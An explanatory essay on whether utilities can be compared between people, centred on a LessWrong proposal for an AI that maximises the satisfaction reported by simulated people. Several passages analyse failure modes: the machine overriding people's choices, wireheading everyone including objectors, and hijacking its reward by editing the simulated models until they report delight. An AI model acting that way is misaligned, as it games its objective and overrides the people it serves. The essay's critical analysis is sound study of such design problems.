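# Can a machine maximise the number of happy people without a canonical utility?

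## What a utility number means and why two people's cannot simply be added

In *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, a thread on the rationality and artificial intelligence forum LessWrong, Dolores proposed an AI that would maximise the average satisfaction that simulated people report. A critic objected that there is "no canonical way of comparing utilities between people", and so no canonical way of averaging them. Dolores replied that one can still build "a machine that maximizes the number of happy people", and that "Calling it utility is just short hand."

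"FAI" stands for "friendly AI", an AI that reliably acts for people's good. In economics and decision theory, utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is from someone's point of view, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Any such scale needs a zero and a unit. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and both readings are correct because people chose each scale's zero and the size of its degree. A canonical utility would be one whose zero and unit were settled by facts rather than chosen by a designer, so that anyone could add one person's numbers to another's. The critic denied that people's utilities are canonical. Whether Dolores's reply avoids this objection depends on what a machine has to know about people before it can count the happy ones.

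### Three things called utility

In its oldest use, "utility" is a psychological term. Until the early twentieth century, according to the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, writers on utility widely understood it as a quantity in the mind, often the degree of pleasure and absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of modern utilitarianism (the doctrine that the right act is the one that brings about the greatest total utility for everyone), leaned towards thinking both that only pleasure and pain matter morally and that people are motivated only by their own pleasure and pain. Anyone who holds both views can use "utility" to mean both what is good for people and what they want.

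Preference and pleasure differ as soon as someone wants something other than her own pleasure. A soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades prefers that outcome to the alternatives, even though it is not the pleasant one. In modern decision theory, the utility of an outcome measures how strongly a person wants it, for whatever reason, so she may not enjoy an outcome with high utility. One participant in the LessWrong thread likewise told Dolores that a utility function encodes a rational agent's preferences and does not represent how happy the agent is.

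A machine's objective function is a further quantity, the one its builders design it to maximise. In another LessWrong discussion, *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, a commenter imagined a rational AI trying to improve the world and pointed out that its utility function need not be a sum of the utility functions of the people it cares about. Engineers can in principle design a machine to maximise any quantity it can compute, such as the number of trees in a park or the number of people who answer yes to a question.

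So Dolores was right about the shorthand, provided that "utility" means the objective function. The critic's objection applies only to objectives built by adding or averaging numbers that represent different people's preferences, so it doesn't rule out such a machine. It is safest to use "utility" for the preference number, "happiness" for the feeling and "objective function" for the machine's target, because a claim that is true of one is often false of another.

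### Rankings without sizes

At a minimum, a utility number records the order of a person's preferences. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 2024 essay by the Australian economist Yew-Kwang Ng, describes three alternatives: your present situation, your present situation plus a bite from a non-poisonous ant, and being thrown into a pool of boiling water. Almost everyone ranks them in that order. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 express the ranking, and so do 100, 99 and −5,000. Utility in this sense is ordinal, which means the numbers can be changed without losing any meaning as long as their order stays the same.

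The size of the difference between two ordinal utilities carries no information. Even for one person, this scale cannot show whether the step from 3 to 2 matters more than the step from 2 to 1. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) stressed that this problem has nothing to do with other minds. Someone who has only her own ranking cannot compare the sizes of her own gains, so she has nothing to compare with a neighbour's.

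Economists adopted this thin notion of utility in the 1930s because they wanted to explain what people buy at what prices, and a ranking is enough for that. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, grants that different numberings of the same preferences yield the same demand. Rankings also let economists call a change an improvement when it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. But most decisions that a government or a powerful machine might take help some people and hurt others, and separate rankings cannot show whether such a decision is an improvement overall.

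### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ordinal utility also left a gap in the theory of individual choice. Decision theorists had said that a rational person facing uncertainty picks the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. But averages of purely ordinal numbers are meaningless. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by showing that a person's choices between gambles reveal more about her utilities than her ranking of the outcomes does. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

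The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, in its usual modern form, assumes that one person's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, or axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, she either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, then she likes p at least as much as r. Continuity requires that if she prefers p to q and q to r, then some gamble between p and r is exactly as good to her as q. This rules out outcomes so good or so bad that their odds cease to matter. Independence requires that if she prefers p to q, she also prefers a given chance of p, with r otherwise, to the same chance of q, with r otherwise, so the part that the two gambles share makes no difference.

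If Carol's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, and she prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. We can find u from her choices alone. Suppose she prefers a week by the sea to a week in a city, and a week in a city to a week at home. We set home at 0 and the sea at 1, then offer her a choice between the city for certain and a gamble that yields the sea with probability p and home otherwise. We vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, the city has utility 0.7, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

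The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply every number by some a greater than zero and add any b, so that u becomes au + b, the expected utility of every gamble changes in the same way, because probabilities sum to one. The order of the gambles therefore stays the same. This is called a positive affine transformation; converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. No other kind of change preserves the order of every gamble. Squaring Carol's numbers keeps the order of her three weeks but turns 0.7 into 0.49, which would wrongly imply that she is indifferent between the city and a 49 per cent chance of the sea with home otherwise. Positive affine transformations also preserve the ratios of differences between utilities. For Carol, the step from home to the city is always seven-thirds the size of the step from the city to the sea.

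That makes the scale cardinal, since it records relative differences as well as order, though its zero and unit are still arbitrary. It does not make the scale a measure of feeling. Carol may enjoy the city seven-tenths as much as the sea, taking home as zero, or she may enjoy it less than that and dislike taking chances, and her choices between gambles are consistent with both. Quiggin (2002) notes in *Expected utility* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves denied that the cardinal character of their numbers had any normative significance. Ng disagrees, and claims to have proved that the von Neumann–Morgenstern function coincides with the older, subjective kind of utility, given that people cannot perceive arbitrarily small differences. Even if he is right, his result applies to one person at a time and leaves the unit of her scale arbitrary.

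Real people may not meet the four conditions, as the critic in the thread also pointed out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers doubt that rationality demands completeness, since a person may simply have no view about some pairs of options; most decision theorists ask only that she could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules. That is a practical worry for anyone who wants to extract a utility function from a human being, but the trouble with addition arises even between two people whose preferences meet all four conditions.

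### Ann, Ben and the free unit

A machine is choosing between two plans that would each affect both Ann and Ben. Ann prefers plan A and Ben prefers plan B. Each has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and the machine adds their utilities for each plan.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 |
| Ben, with his numbers doubled | 0 | 4 |
| Sum with Ben's doubled numbers | 3 | 4 |

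With the original numbers, plan A wins 3 to 2. Doubling Ben's numbers is a positive affine transformation with a = 2 and b = 0, so the new numbers describe the same preferences, including which gambles he would accept or refuse. But plan B now wins 4 to 3. Any multiplier above 1.5 makes plan B win. Averaging doesn't help, because it divides both totals by two.

The doubled numbers would exaggerate how much Ben cares if his original numbers had been true to a standard that he and Ann shared, but the theorem provides no such standard. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* describes two people who disagree about which of three states of the world is best. One scores them 0, 1 and 3, the other scores them 0, 2,000 and 1,000, and the sum favours the middle state. The first person objects that the second has cheated and should have used 0, 2 and 1, which would make the last state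 win. The post concludes that there is "no objective way to resolve this dispute". Its author adds in the comments that there is no such thing as an unweighted sum, since every choice of units already gives some people more influence than others.

The choice of zero does not affect this comparison. Adding 10 to both of Ben's numbers raises both totals by 10, so plan A still has the higher total. As long as the same people exist whichever plan the machine picks, only the choice of units can change which total is higher. A designer can make the totals definite by fixing the units by convention, such as rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. The economist John Harsanyi's theorem about gambles gives a reason to rank outcomes by some weighted sum, but it does not determine the weights.

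### Levels, gains and a line

"Comparing people's utilities" can mean several things, and a machine need not do all of them. It can mean comparing levels, such as saying that Ann is better off than Ben. It can mean comparing gains and losses, such as saying that Ann gains more from plan A than Ben loses by it. It can also mean comparing each person with a threshold, such as saying that Ann is above it and Ben is below it.

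Different rules for choosing between plans require different comparisons between people. A rule that adds utilities over a fixed set of people requires comparing only their gains, so it would work if everyone's utilities were in the same unit, even if nobody knew who was better off than whom. A rule that always helps the worst-off person requires comparing only levels. The rule in Dolores's reply, which ranks outcomes by how many people are happy, requires a line between happy and not happy. Like the height bar at a fairground ride, the line only sorts people into those who reach it and those who don't, and how far above it someone is makes no difference to the count.

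To count happy people, "happy" must mark the same level of well-being in everyone. Calling Ann happy and Ben unhappy then implies that Ann is better off than Ben, which is a coarse comparison of their levels of well-being. Counting therefore requires less than adding utilities does, but it still requires a comparison between people.

Preferences alone do not provide a way to compare two people's utilities. Hausman considered whether someone high in her own preference ranking could count as better off than someone low in his. He argued that on an ordinal scale only the very top and the very bottom have a clear meaning, and everything between them is undifferentiated. Counting the alternatives above and below an outcome does not fix its position, because how finely to divide the alternatives is arbitrary, and once gambles are included there are infinitely many on either side of any outcome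 in the middle. "Halfway up" a ranking therefore has no definite meaning.

A von Neumann–Morgenstern scale also has no fixed zero. Suppose a machine counts Ben as happy whenever his utility is above zero. With his original utilities of 0 and 2, he counts as happy only under plan B. Adding 1 to both makes him count as happy under either plan, and subtracting 3 from both makes him count as happy under neither, though his preferences and his life stay the same. The choice of zero therefore affects how many people the machine counts as happy under each plan, even though it did not affect which plan had the larger sum.

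Some decision theorists fix the zero by assigning it to any proposition that is certain to be true. Positive numbers then represent good news and negative numbers bad news, relative to what a person already expects. If a prisoner expects to serve ten years and learns that she will serve eight, the news has positive utility, but she may still be miserable.

### Is there a fact to compare?

The technical point about units is part of an older argument over whether one person's satisfaction can be measured against another's at all. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if it held in the same proportion for every kind of feeling. In the terms used above, such a difference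 would multiply everything a person feels by the same number and leave all her choices unchanged.

The British economist Lionel Robbins gave the classic argument against comparing different people's satisfaction in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Many economists of his day argued that an extra pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction as long as output does not fall. Robbins accepted that each person can rank the uses of his own money, but denied that this allows comparisons between people. If two observers disagree about whether a man prefers n to m, they can ask him or watch what he does. If they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than another man gets from £2,000, asking both men does not settle the question, because each can report only on himself, and testing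 their bloodstreams would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction".

Robbins knew that people compare each other's satisfaction every day, but he thought the variety of their assumptions showed that these were conventions. Western democracies, for example, assume for tax purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If a man insisted that members of his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income, one could call the claim hateful, as Robbins plainly thought it was, but one could not refute it.

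Robbins's position was milder than his reputation suggests. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a comment he published in 1938, in which he called political calculations that fail to treat people as if they were equal "morally revolting" in most cases. He wanted economists who claim that a transfer has raised social welfare to state openly that they are assuming people have equal capacity for satisfaction. On his view, a designer who gives Ann and Ben equal weight may be doing the right thing, but has not measured how their utilities compare. Policy has gone on relying on comparisons that much of theory rejects. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) gives progressive taxation and national insurance as examples.

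Ng, by contrast, argues in his 2024 essay that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. He returns to the ant and the boiling water and observes that most people will agree that your preference for the ant bite over the boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as *my* preference for no bite over a bite, which is hard to deny. Finer cases are harder to judge, but that does not show that there is nothing to compare, just as difficulty in judging which of two oddly shaped jars holds more water does not show that volume is unreal. He also rejects the idea that such comparisons are value judgements, because someone who wanted to minimise total welfare could agree with every one of them and draw the opposite conclusion about what to do.

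The example shows that comparison is sometimes possible, but it doesn't provide a common unit. Ng takes the unit from the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 took it as a first principle that the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure is equal in everyone. Ng derives this principle from his Weak Majority Preference Criterion, under which, in a population of even size, x is socially better than y if at least half the people prefer x to y and nobody prefers y to x. If half the people become better off by a step just too small to notice and the other half become worse off by such a step, social welfare should stay the same. The change can then be repeated with the halves rearranged so that everyone except two people returns to where they began. One of the two has now gained two steps and the other has lost two. Welfare has still not changed, so one person's steps count the same as another's.

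The derivation is neat, but its conclusion depends mostly on the criterion. Under that criterion, a change that one half of society can notice outweighs any change that the other half cannot, whichever people make up the halves. Jevons's thousand-times-more-susceptible man would say that his unnoticed steps are worth more than other people's noticed ones. The argument contains no evidence against him and simply gives him the same weight as everyone else. This looks very much like the assumption of equality that Robbins wanted economists to declare. Ng has also suggested that neurology may one day correlate happiness with some measurable reaction in the brain. That would require an answer to Robbins's remark about blood, since researchers could calibrate the instrument only against what each person says about himself.

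Hausman's analysis suggests that the two camps are partly talking about different things. He agrees that people compare one another's welfare in ordinary life, but sees little reason to think they are comparing how well each person's preferences are satisfied. Ng's examples appeal to pain and enjoyment. Robbins's case is strongest when applied to preference rankings, where the only things to compare are positions in two separate lists. It is weaker for feelings, since both people have at least something of the same kind.

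Feelings may also have a natural zero. "When I am neither enjoying nor suffering, my welfare is zero," Ng writes in the 1997 paper, and he assumes everyone can tell this about themselves. If so, happiness resembles temperature measured from absolute zero, and we can still multiply a person's numbers by a but can no longer add b. Ann's happiness still could not be added to Ben's, because we could double his numbers alone, and that could reverse which option has the higher total. But doubling never moves a number across zero, so the machine would count the same number of people above zero whatever units it used. Ng's zero, however, divides enjoyment from suffering, and someone barely above it is not what most people mean by a happy person. A threshold set some number of units above zero would again depend on the size of the unit.

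## A proposed machine that asks simulated people how satisfied they are

Dolores wanted the machine to ask detailed simulations of people how satisfied they are. The idea responded to *So You Want to Save the World*, Luke Muehlhauser's article on the unsolved problems of building a friendly AI. The article cites work from 2011, so the thread dates from that year or later. Dolores gathered from the article that researchers hoped to extract a clean mathematical utility function that holds for everyone from human values, and thought this might be impossible. Asking people looked far easier, and people can say how satisfied they are even if their values are inconsistent.

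### How the machine would choose

The machine would need a model of each person that answers questions as that person would. Dolores assumed it could build such models, reasoning that a system unable to model people would not be an AI at all. For each option, the machine would predict the resulting future and run every model through it. It would ask each model at various times how satisfied it was with its life, add up the answers over time, and average the totals across people. It would then pick the option with the highest average.

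Dolores added two safeguards. The first requires every answer to lie between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. Otherwise, one person who reported a satisfaction of ten billion could outweigh everyone else. Philosophers call such a person a utility monster. The second lets each person, as she is now, veto the people she might become. The machine shows her present model a predicted future self and asks whether that is still her. If she says no, the future self's answer counts as zero, however high it was.

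The critic who posts as Nisan and denied that utilities are canonical also saw no reason why average utility should be bounded. Dolores replied that the bound was deliberate, because people reporting on an open-ended scale would have an incentive to exaggerate. Nisan warned that without the veto the machine would turn everyone into little cards that read "I am as happy as can be". Nisan also asked what the machine should do when the population changes, and Dolores answered with a separate rule for new people.

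Nisan's most disturbing objection was that the models might themselves be people. To find out that a famine is bad, the machine would have to run billions of models through one and ask them how satisfied they were. If a model good enough to answer for Ann can also suffer as Ann would, then simulating a famine causes the suffering of a real one, even if the machine goes on to reject that future. A machine that compared a thousand futures would create a thousand simulated populations, 999 of them in futures it rejected. Their suffering would not lower the machine's score, which covers only the future under consideration. Dolores did not answer this objection.

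### What the shorthand gets right

Nisan's objection about consistency was that asking people how much utility they have cannot produce a utility function, because human preferences do not fit one. Dan, for example, might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. No utility function can represent these preferences, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee than cocoa, and cocoa than tea. Real people may be even harder to represent. Another LessWrong post, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, describes psychological models of choice in which the weight of a past experience depends on whether it came early or late. If people choose this way, the same experiences in a different order can lead to a different decision.

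But Dan can still drink all three and say how satisfied he is with each. If he gives tea 7, coffee 6 and cocoa 5, the machine can rank the drinks without a cycle. The commenter Mitchell Porter asked whether Dolores could state a personal utility function. Dolores admitted to perhaps not knowing it, but claimed to know "roughly how satisfied I am with my life right now". That is enough for the machine. Its objective function gives every predicted future one number, so it can rank all of them consistently even if no human could.

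Dolores accepted that the machine would sometimes override what people want. For example, it would give Dan tea although he would rather have cocoa. One commenter thought the proposal replaced the question of what is best for people with the question of what they would choose. Dolores corrected this, saying that the machine maximises the life satisfaction it expects people to report. If someone wanted to try heroin, the machine would stop him, because it would predict that the drug would lower his long-run satisfaction by more than the annoyance of being stopped.

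Nisan's objection about comparing people applies to reports as well as to preferences. The machine can average what people report, but a higher average means that people are better off overall only if one point of reported satisfaction means about the same in everyone. Averaging a Celsius reading from Paris with a Fahrenheit one from Boston has a similar problem, because the result would change if Boston switched to Celsius, even if neither city got warmer or colder.

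### From an average to a headcount

The proposed machine maximises average satisfaction, whereas the machine in Dolores's reply maximises the number of happy people. Suppose five people report their satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and anyone at 7 or above counts as happy. In one future they report 10, 10, 10, 3 and 3. In another they report 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. The proposed machine picks the first future because its average is higher, at 7.2 compared with 6.8. The machine in Dolores's reply picks the second because four people are happy instead of three.

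Dolores may have been speaking loosely and meant only that the machine would make people happy. The difference still matters, because Nisan had attacked averaging and Dolores defended counting in reply. Counting would have been easier to defend, since it requires less comparison between people. But Dolores never said where the line between happy and unhappy should lie, and the later exchanges in the thread all return to adding or averaging.

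### Satisfied compared with whom?

The machine would ask roughly this question: assuming you understand standard deviations, how satisfied are you with your life right now, in standard deviations, "relative to the average"? A standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average, and is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. An answer of −2 means the person is two standard deviations less satisfied than average.

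The question is unclear about whose average it means, but the most natural reading is the average of everyone alive at the time. Suppose we could read everyone's true satisfaction on a shared scale from 0 to 10, and the machine had to choose between two futures for the same five people.

| | First future | Second future |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of satisfaction | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 |
| Average level | 5 | 7 |
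| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.63 |
| Answers relative to that future's own average | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −2 | 1.58, 0, 0, 0, −1.58 |
| Average answer | 0 | 0 |
| People above that future's average | 4 | 1 |

All five people are better off in the second future, and the worst-off person rises from 1 to 6. Yet the average answer is zero in both futures, because distances above an average always cancel distances below it. A machine that maximised the average answer would therefore rate every future it could bring about the same, including the famine. If everyone were equally satisfied, the standard deviation would be zero, and each person's answer would be undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

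Counting happy people makes matters worse if "happy" means above average. The first future has four people above its average and the second has only one, so the machine would choose the first, even though everyone is worse off in it. It could even raise the count just by harming someone. If all five people are at 7, nobody is above average. If the machine pushes one of them down to 6, the average drops to 6.8 and the count rises from zero to four, because the other four are now above average.

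Dolores could avoid all this by fixing the comparison group in advance. Suppose a survey taken before anyone switched the machine on found an average level of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and everyone in every future answers relative to that survey. In the first future the answers are still 0.5 four times and −2 once, which average 0. In the second they are 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, which average 1. The second future now ranks higher, as it should. It also ranks higher on the number of people above the old average, with five compared to four.

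This repair gives everyone a common zero and a common unit, which Nisan said the facts do not supply. The size of the unit doesn't matter, because if the survey's standard deviation had been 1, every answer would double and the same future would win. The problem is the assumption that the unit measures the same amount of satisfaction in every person. To answer, Ann has to judge how satisfied the people in the old survey were and then place herself among them, so the machine has passed the interpersonal comparison on to her. If she feels everything a thousand times as strongly as her neighbour, as Jevons imagined, and assumes that other people feel as she does, both of them may answer +1, and the machine will treat them alike. That may be fair, but the designer has stipulated it, much as Robbins thought tax authorities do.

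"The average" could also mean each person's own past average. A change would then count for more in people whose satisfaction has varied less. If the standard deviation of past satisfaction is half a point for Ann and two points for Ben, a one-point rise counts as 2 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben, which gives Ann four times the weight.

Fixing the comparison group also removes any natural limit on the answers. In a future much better than the past, people might honestly report 10 or 50 standard deviations, so Dolores would still need a separate cap. The machine would then do nothing to improve a life already at the cap. Later in the thread, Dolores explained the bound differently, saying that each person gets an equal, finite share of the machine's utility and may divide it among possible futures as she likes, so "it's basically a vote".

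Asking people to vote can lead to a different choice from adding up their reports of satisfaction. Suppose Ann's satisfaction would be 9 in future A and 7 in future B, while Ben would be miserable in both, at 1 in A and 2 in B. Adding the reports gives 10 for A and 9 for B, so A wins. Now give each person one vote to divide in proportion to those levels. Ann gives 0.56 to A and 0.44 to B, and Ben gives 0.33 to A and 0.67 to B, so B wins by about 1.1 to 0.9. If people may divide their votes however they like, Ann has no reason to keep to these proportions. She would give her whole vote to A, and the machine would again be collecting preferences, which it was supposed to avoid.

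### Who counts as the same person?

For the veto, the machine would ask the present model whether the future one seemed to be a "valid continuation" of it, which Dolores said involved no value judgements. Nisan asked what the models were supposed to base their answers on. If someone can reject a wireheaded version of himself (one whose brain a machine stimulates directly to produce pleasure) because he doesn't want to become that, then a racist can reject a version of himself that is no longer racist for the same reason. If the models should ignore values and look for the same core personality traits, the problem is that those traits change over a long life. Nisan expected to be very different in 200 years.

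Dolores accepted the racist's veto and asked whether Nisan would rather have the designers write their own morality into the machine. The only concession was that the models might answer as though they knew every fact the AI knows, so that nobody would be racist out of ignorance. But the racist could veto this too, because a version of him who knew everything the AI knows might be a different man, and the original might deny that this man speaks for him.

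Letting the racist decide still builds a value judgement into the machine, because it gives the man of today authority over the man he would be in ten years, who might be glad that he had changed. If he would reject his reformed self, the machine doesn't count that self's satisfaction. A future in which he stays racist and is fairly content then scores higher than one in which he reforms and is happier, so the machine would try to keep him as he is.

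Dolores later made the rule stricter, so that a future self can add to the score only if all its past versions, checked at some interval, agree that it is a valid continuation of them. If each self had to satisfy only the one just before it, the machine could lift Ann's mood a little every month, and each month's Ann would recognise the next, until she was blissful and inert. But the stricter rule also lets Ann at twenty reject Ann at seventy for having lost her faith or her ambition, even if she lost it slowly and for good reasons. A rule strict enough to stop slow manipulation will also stop much ordinary growing up unless it can distinguish the two, which requires a judgement about which changes are good. Nisan had pointed out at the start that distinguishing good preferences from bad ones was the problem they were trying to solve.

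Nisan concluded that "valid continuation" is a confused concept, and that Dolores might as well ask the models whether the future self is a "wakalix". Muehlhauser was more hopeful about vague ideas. *So You Want to Save the World* lists several fuzzy concepts that people have made exact, including rationality, which it says von Neumann and Morgenstern made exact. Nisan probably overstated the case, since people who fear that dementia would leave them no longer themselves do mean something by it. But their answers would surely depend on how the machine described the future self, and Dolores had no rule for describing it.

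### Does the veto stop wireheading?

Dolores claimed at the outset that nobody would get wireheaded. One commenter disagreed, offering mock congratulations that the AI had chosen a future in which it keeps everyone in a well-protected vegetative state, answering any stimulus by reporting that their happiness has reached the upper bound. Dolores replied that this could happen only if everyone looked at the "happy monster" and agreed that it spoke for them.

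Under the rule, a veto turns one person's score into a zero, which the machine averages with everyone else's scores, so it can still choose a future that some people veto. Suppose ten people answer on a scale from 0 to 1. In an ordinary future, all ten report 0.6 and nobody objects, so the average is 0.6. In another future, the machine wireheads everybody. Seven people accept their blissful selves, who each report 1, and three refuse, so they count as 0. The average is 0.7, so the machine wireheads all ten, including the three who refused.

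The standard-deviation scale makes this worse, because zero on that scale means average satisfaction. If Ben would report −1.5 in every ordinary future, the machine can improve its score by turning him into something he would reject, because his veto would raise his score from −1.5 to 0. To prevent this, Dolores would have to give a veto the lowest score on the scale, and even then the scores of enough willing people could outweigh the vetoes of the unwilling.

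Another commenter asked whether an unapproved future self should rule out the whole future instead. This rule would protect the three who refused. But it would also let one person who rejects every change in himself block every future in which he changes. With billions of people, the machine might have no permitted option left.

Even a perfect veto would stop only the changes that people recognise as unacceptable. The machine would search for the future self that reports the most satisfaction among those the present self would accept. For Ann, it might find a woman who remembers Ann's childhood, loves the same people and tells the same jokes, but feels elated all day whatever happens to those people. Ann might well accept her. It is hard to tell whether this change would be a cure for low spirits or a subtle kind of wireheading, and the machine would have settled the question by asking Ann,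 who had seen only the result.

AI researchers also use "wireheading" to describe a machine tampering with its own reward. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* warns that an agent whose only goal is to maximise its reward may hijack its own reward function, and contrasts it with an agent whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. The risk for Dolores's machine depends on how its builders write the objective. Tampering with the models only makes the machine's predictions worse if the objective refers to what real people would report. But if it refers to whatever number the models return, the machine can get the highest score by editing the models until they all report being delighted. The veto would not prevent this, because it is also an answer from a model.

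### The questionnaire

The commenter who had asked about best interests and choices also restated the scheme as a procedure. It runs a set of tests, T, on each person in each possible future to produce a number on a shared scale. It then averages the numbers for each future and chooses the future with the highest average. Dolores agreed with this summary. The commenter thought that something like it could work, but that "the hard part" was to design T so that it captures what actually matters. The proposal seemed to leave that design unspecified and concentrate on the rest of the procedure.

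Dolores saw the black box as an advantage, but the commenter asked what it added. An AI that models your refusal to be wireheaded is already running the mechanism that produces the refusal, so the commenter asked why the AI shouldn't be built to apply that mechanism directly to possible futures. Dolores replied that the AI might predict your refusal without understanding your reasons, just as a neural network can match a system's outputs very well even though its programmer can't explain why it gives a particular output. Asking a model a question is much easier than defining utility over its internal states. The commenter granted that if the AI could not analyse how people form their preferences, simulating them in detail would be the best it could do. Dolores agreed that a more direct method would be better if anyone could find one, and offered the questionnaire as a fallback.

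The machine has some appeal as a fallback, because predicting people's answers is easier than explaining them. But someone still has to write the questions. Asking how satisfied people are with their lives may favour a different future from asking how they feel at the moment, and asking how satisfied they are relative to the average, as Dolores suggested, can give every future the same score. The commenter's charge is therefore fair, although the black box does spare the designers some work.

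Dolores expected that engineers could later replace the questionnaire with a direct analysis of the models, and that the machine might even do this itself to maximise its utility function better. The machine might adopt a faster way of computing the same answers, but it would evaluate any new measure by its existing objective. If a truer measure of happiness led to futures in which people reported less satisfaction, the machine would reject it, so any mistake in the original questions would remain until a human corrected it.

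## Putting everyone's preferences on a common scale

A designer can accept that no scale for comparing preferences is canonical and choose one by adopting a normalisation, a convention that rescales each person's utilities so that everyone has the same zero and unit. The machine can then add them up. A commenter in Dolores's thread suggested the best-known method, which rescales everyone's utilities to fit the same interval.

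### Every scale from 0 to 1

Range normalisation takes the highest and lowest utilities that a person gives to any outcome, max and min, and replaces each of her utilities u with

(u − min) / (max − min).

Each person's utilities can be rescaled so that their worst outcome gets 0, their best gets 1, and the rest keep their relative spacing in between. This is a positive affine transformation, so the person's choices between gambles stay the same. Rescaling also cancels any earlier change of units. If Ben gives three outcomes utilities of 0, 2 and 5, they become 0, 0.4 and 1, and doubling all his numbers first gives the same result.

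Nisan replied with an example of two people, A and B, whose preferences are identical except that A strongly wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars. Suppose both value an ice cream at 1, and A also values an odd number of stars at 9. A's utilities then run from 0 to 10 and B's from 0 to 1, so after normalisation an ice cream is worth 0.1 to A and 1 to B. A machine with one ice cream would give it to B. It would even give one to B rather than one each to nine people like A, because those nine would add only 0.9 to the total.

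Nobody can change the number of stars, so A and B make the same choices all their lives. The machine still gives B ten times the weight. Nisan first said that the machine would treat A as the utility monster, but another commenter objected that normalisation works against A. Nisan then conceded that normalisation favours B, because it shrinks the gaps between A's everyday outcomes.

The same commenter doubted that this was unfair, since A's nagging wish might make the ice cream less enjoyable, as stress would. But that objection is about A's enjoyment, and A may never think about the stars. A would still give up as much for an ice cream as B would.

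Nisan thought it odd to calibrate people by extreme outcomes that never happen, and suggested using a basket of familiar ones instead. If the basket holds only "ice cream" and "no ice cream", A and B get equal weight. But if someone barely cares about ice cream, her slight preference would be scaled up to a full unit, and all her other preferences would be scaled up by the same factor. The designer's choice of basket therefore determines who has the most influence. Another suggestion in the thread was to use what people will pay for things, which works only if they all have the same means.

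Some people also want to keep a zero that separates good outcomes from bad ones. The commenter who proposed the formula considered scaling positive and negative utilities separately, but saw that this distorts how good outcomes compare with bad ones. Suppose Carol assigns three outcomes utilities of −10, 0 and 1. A coin toss between the worst and the best has an expected utility of −4.5, so she would much rather have the middle one for certain. Separate scaling changes her utilities to −1, 0 and 1, which would make her indifferent between the coin toss and the middle outcome.

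Range normalisation also fails if a person's utilities have no maximum. One participant imagined someone whose utility equals the number of kittens in existence. This person is indifferent between one kitten for certain and a 1/N chance of N kittens. A designer could keep every value below 1 by giving n kittens the value n/(n + 1). But one kitten would then be worth 0.5 and a one per cent chance of a hundred kittens only about 0.0099, so the new scale would no longer represent the person's indifference.

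The reply was that the universe can hold only a finite number of kittens, M, so each kitten is worth 1/M. That makes the formula work, but if M is a trillion, the kitten lover has almost no influence over any decision involving a realistic number of kittens. Their influence also depends on an estimate of how much matter is available to make kittens.

### Equal say

Range normalisation looks at only two points on each person's scale. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a method that uses every point in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Variance normalisation replaces each utility u with

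(u − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the person's own utilities across the options. Everyone's utilities then have an average of 0 and a variance, the square of the standard deviation, of 1. Statisticians call the results z-scores. Only the division by the standard deviation affects which option wins, because subtracting the mean shifts the totals of all options equally.

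The paper is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weigh the theories' verdicts, each stated in its own units. The paper says its arguments also apply to comparisons between people. Its test for a normalisation is whether equally credible theories get "equal say", meaning equal influence over decisions. It considers the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. That objection doesn't apply when the scales belong to people, so equal say arguably suits Dolores's problem better than the paper's own.

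To show what is wrong with range normalisation, they imagine Sophie, who has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1 per cent confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001 per cent. The problem arises because almost every decision spans the full range of a scale that sorts everything into two classes, but hardly any decision spans the full range of a scale with rare extremes.

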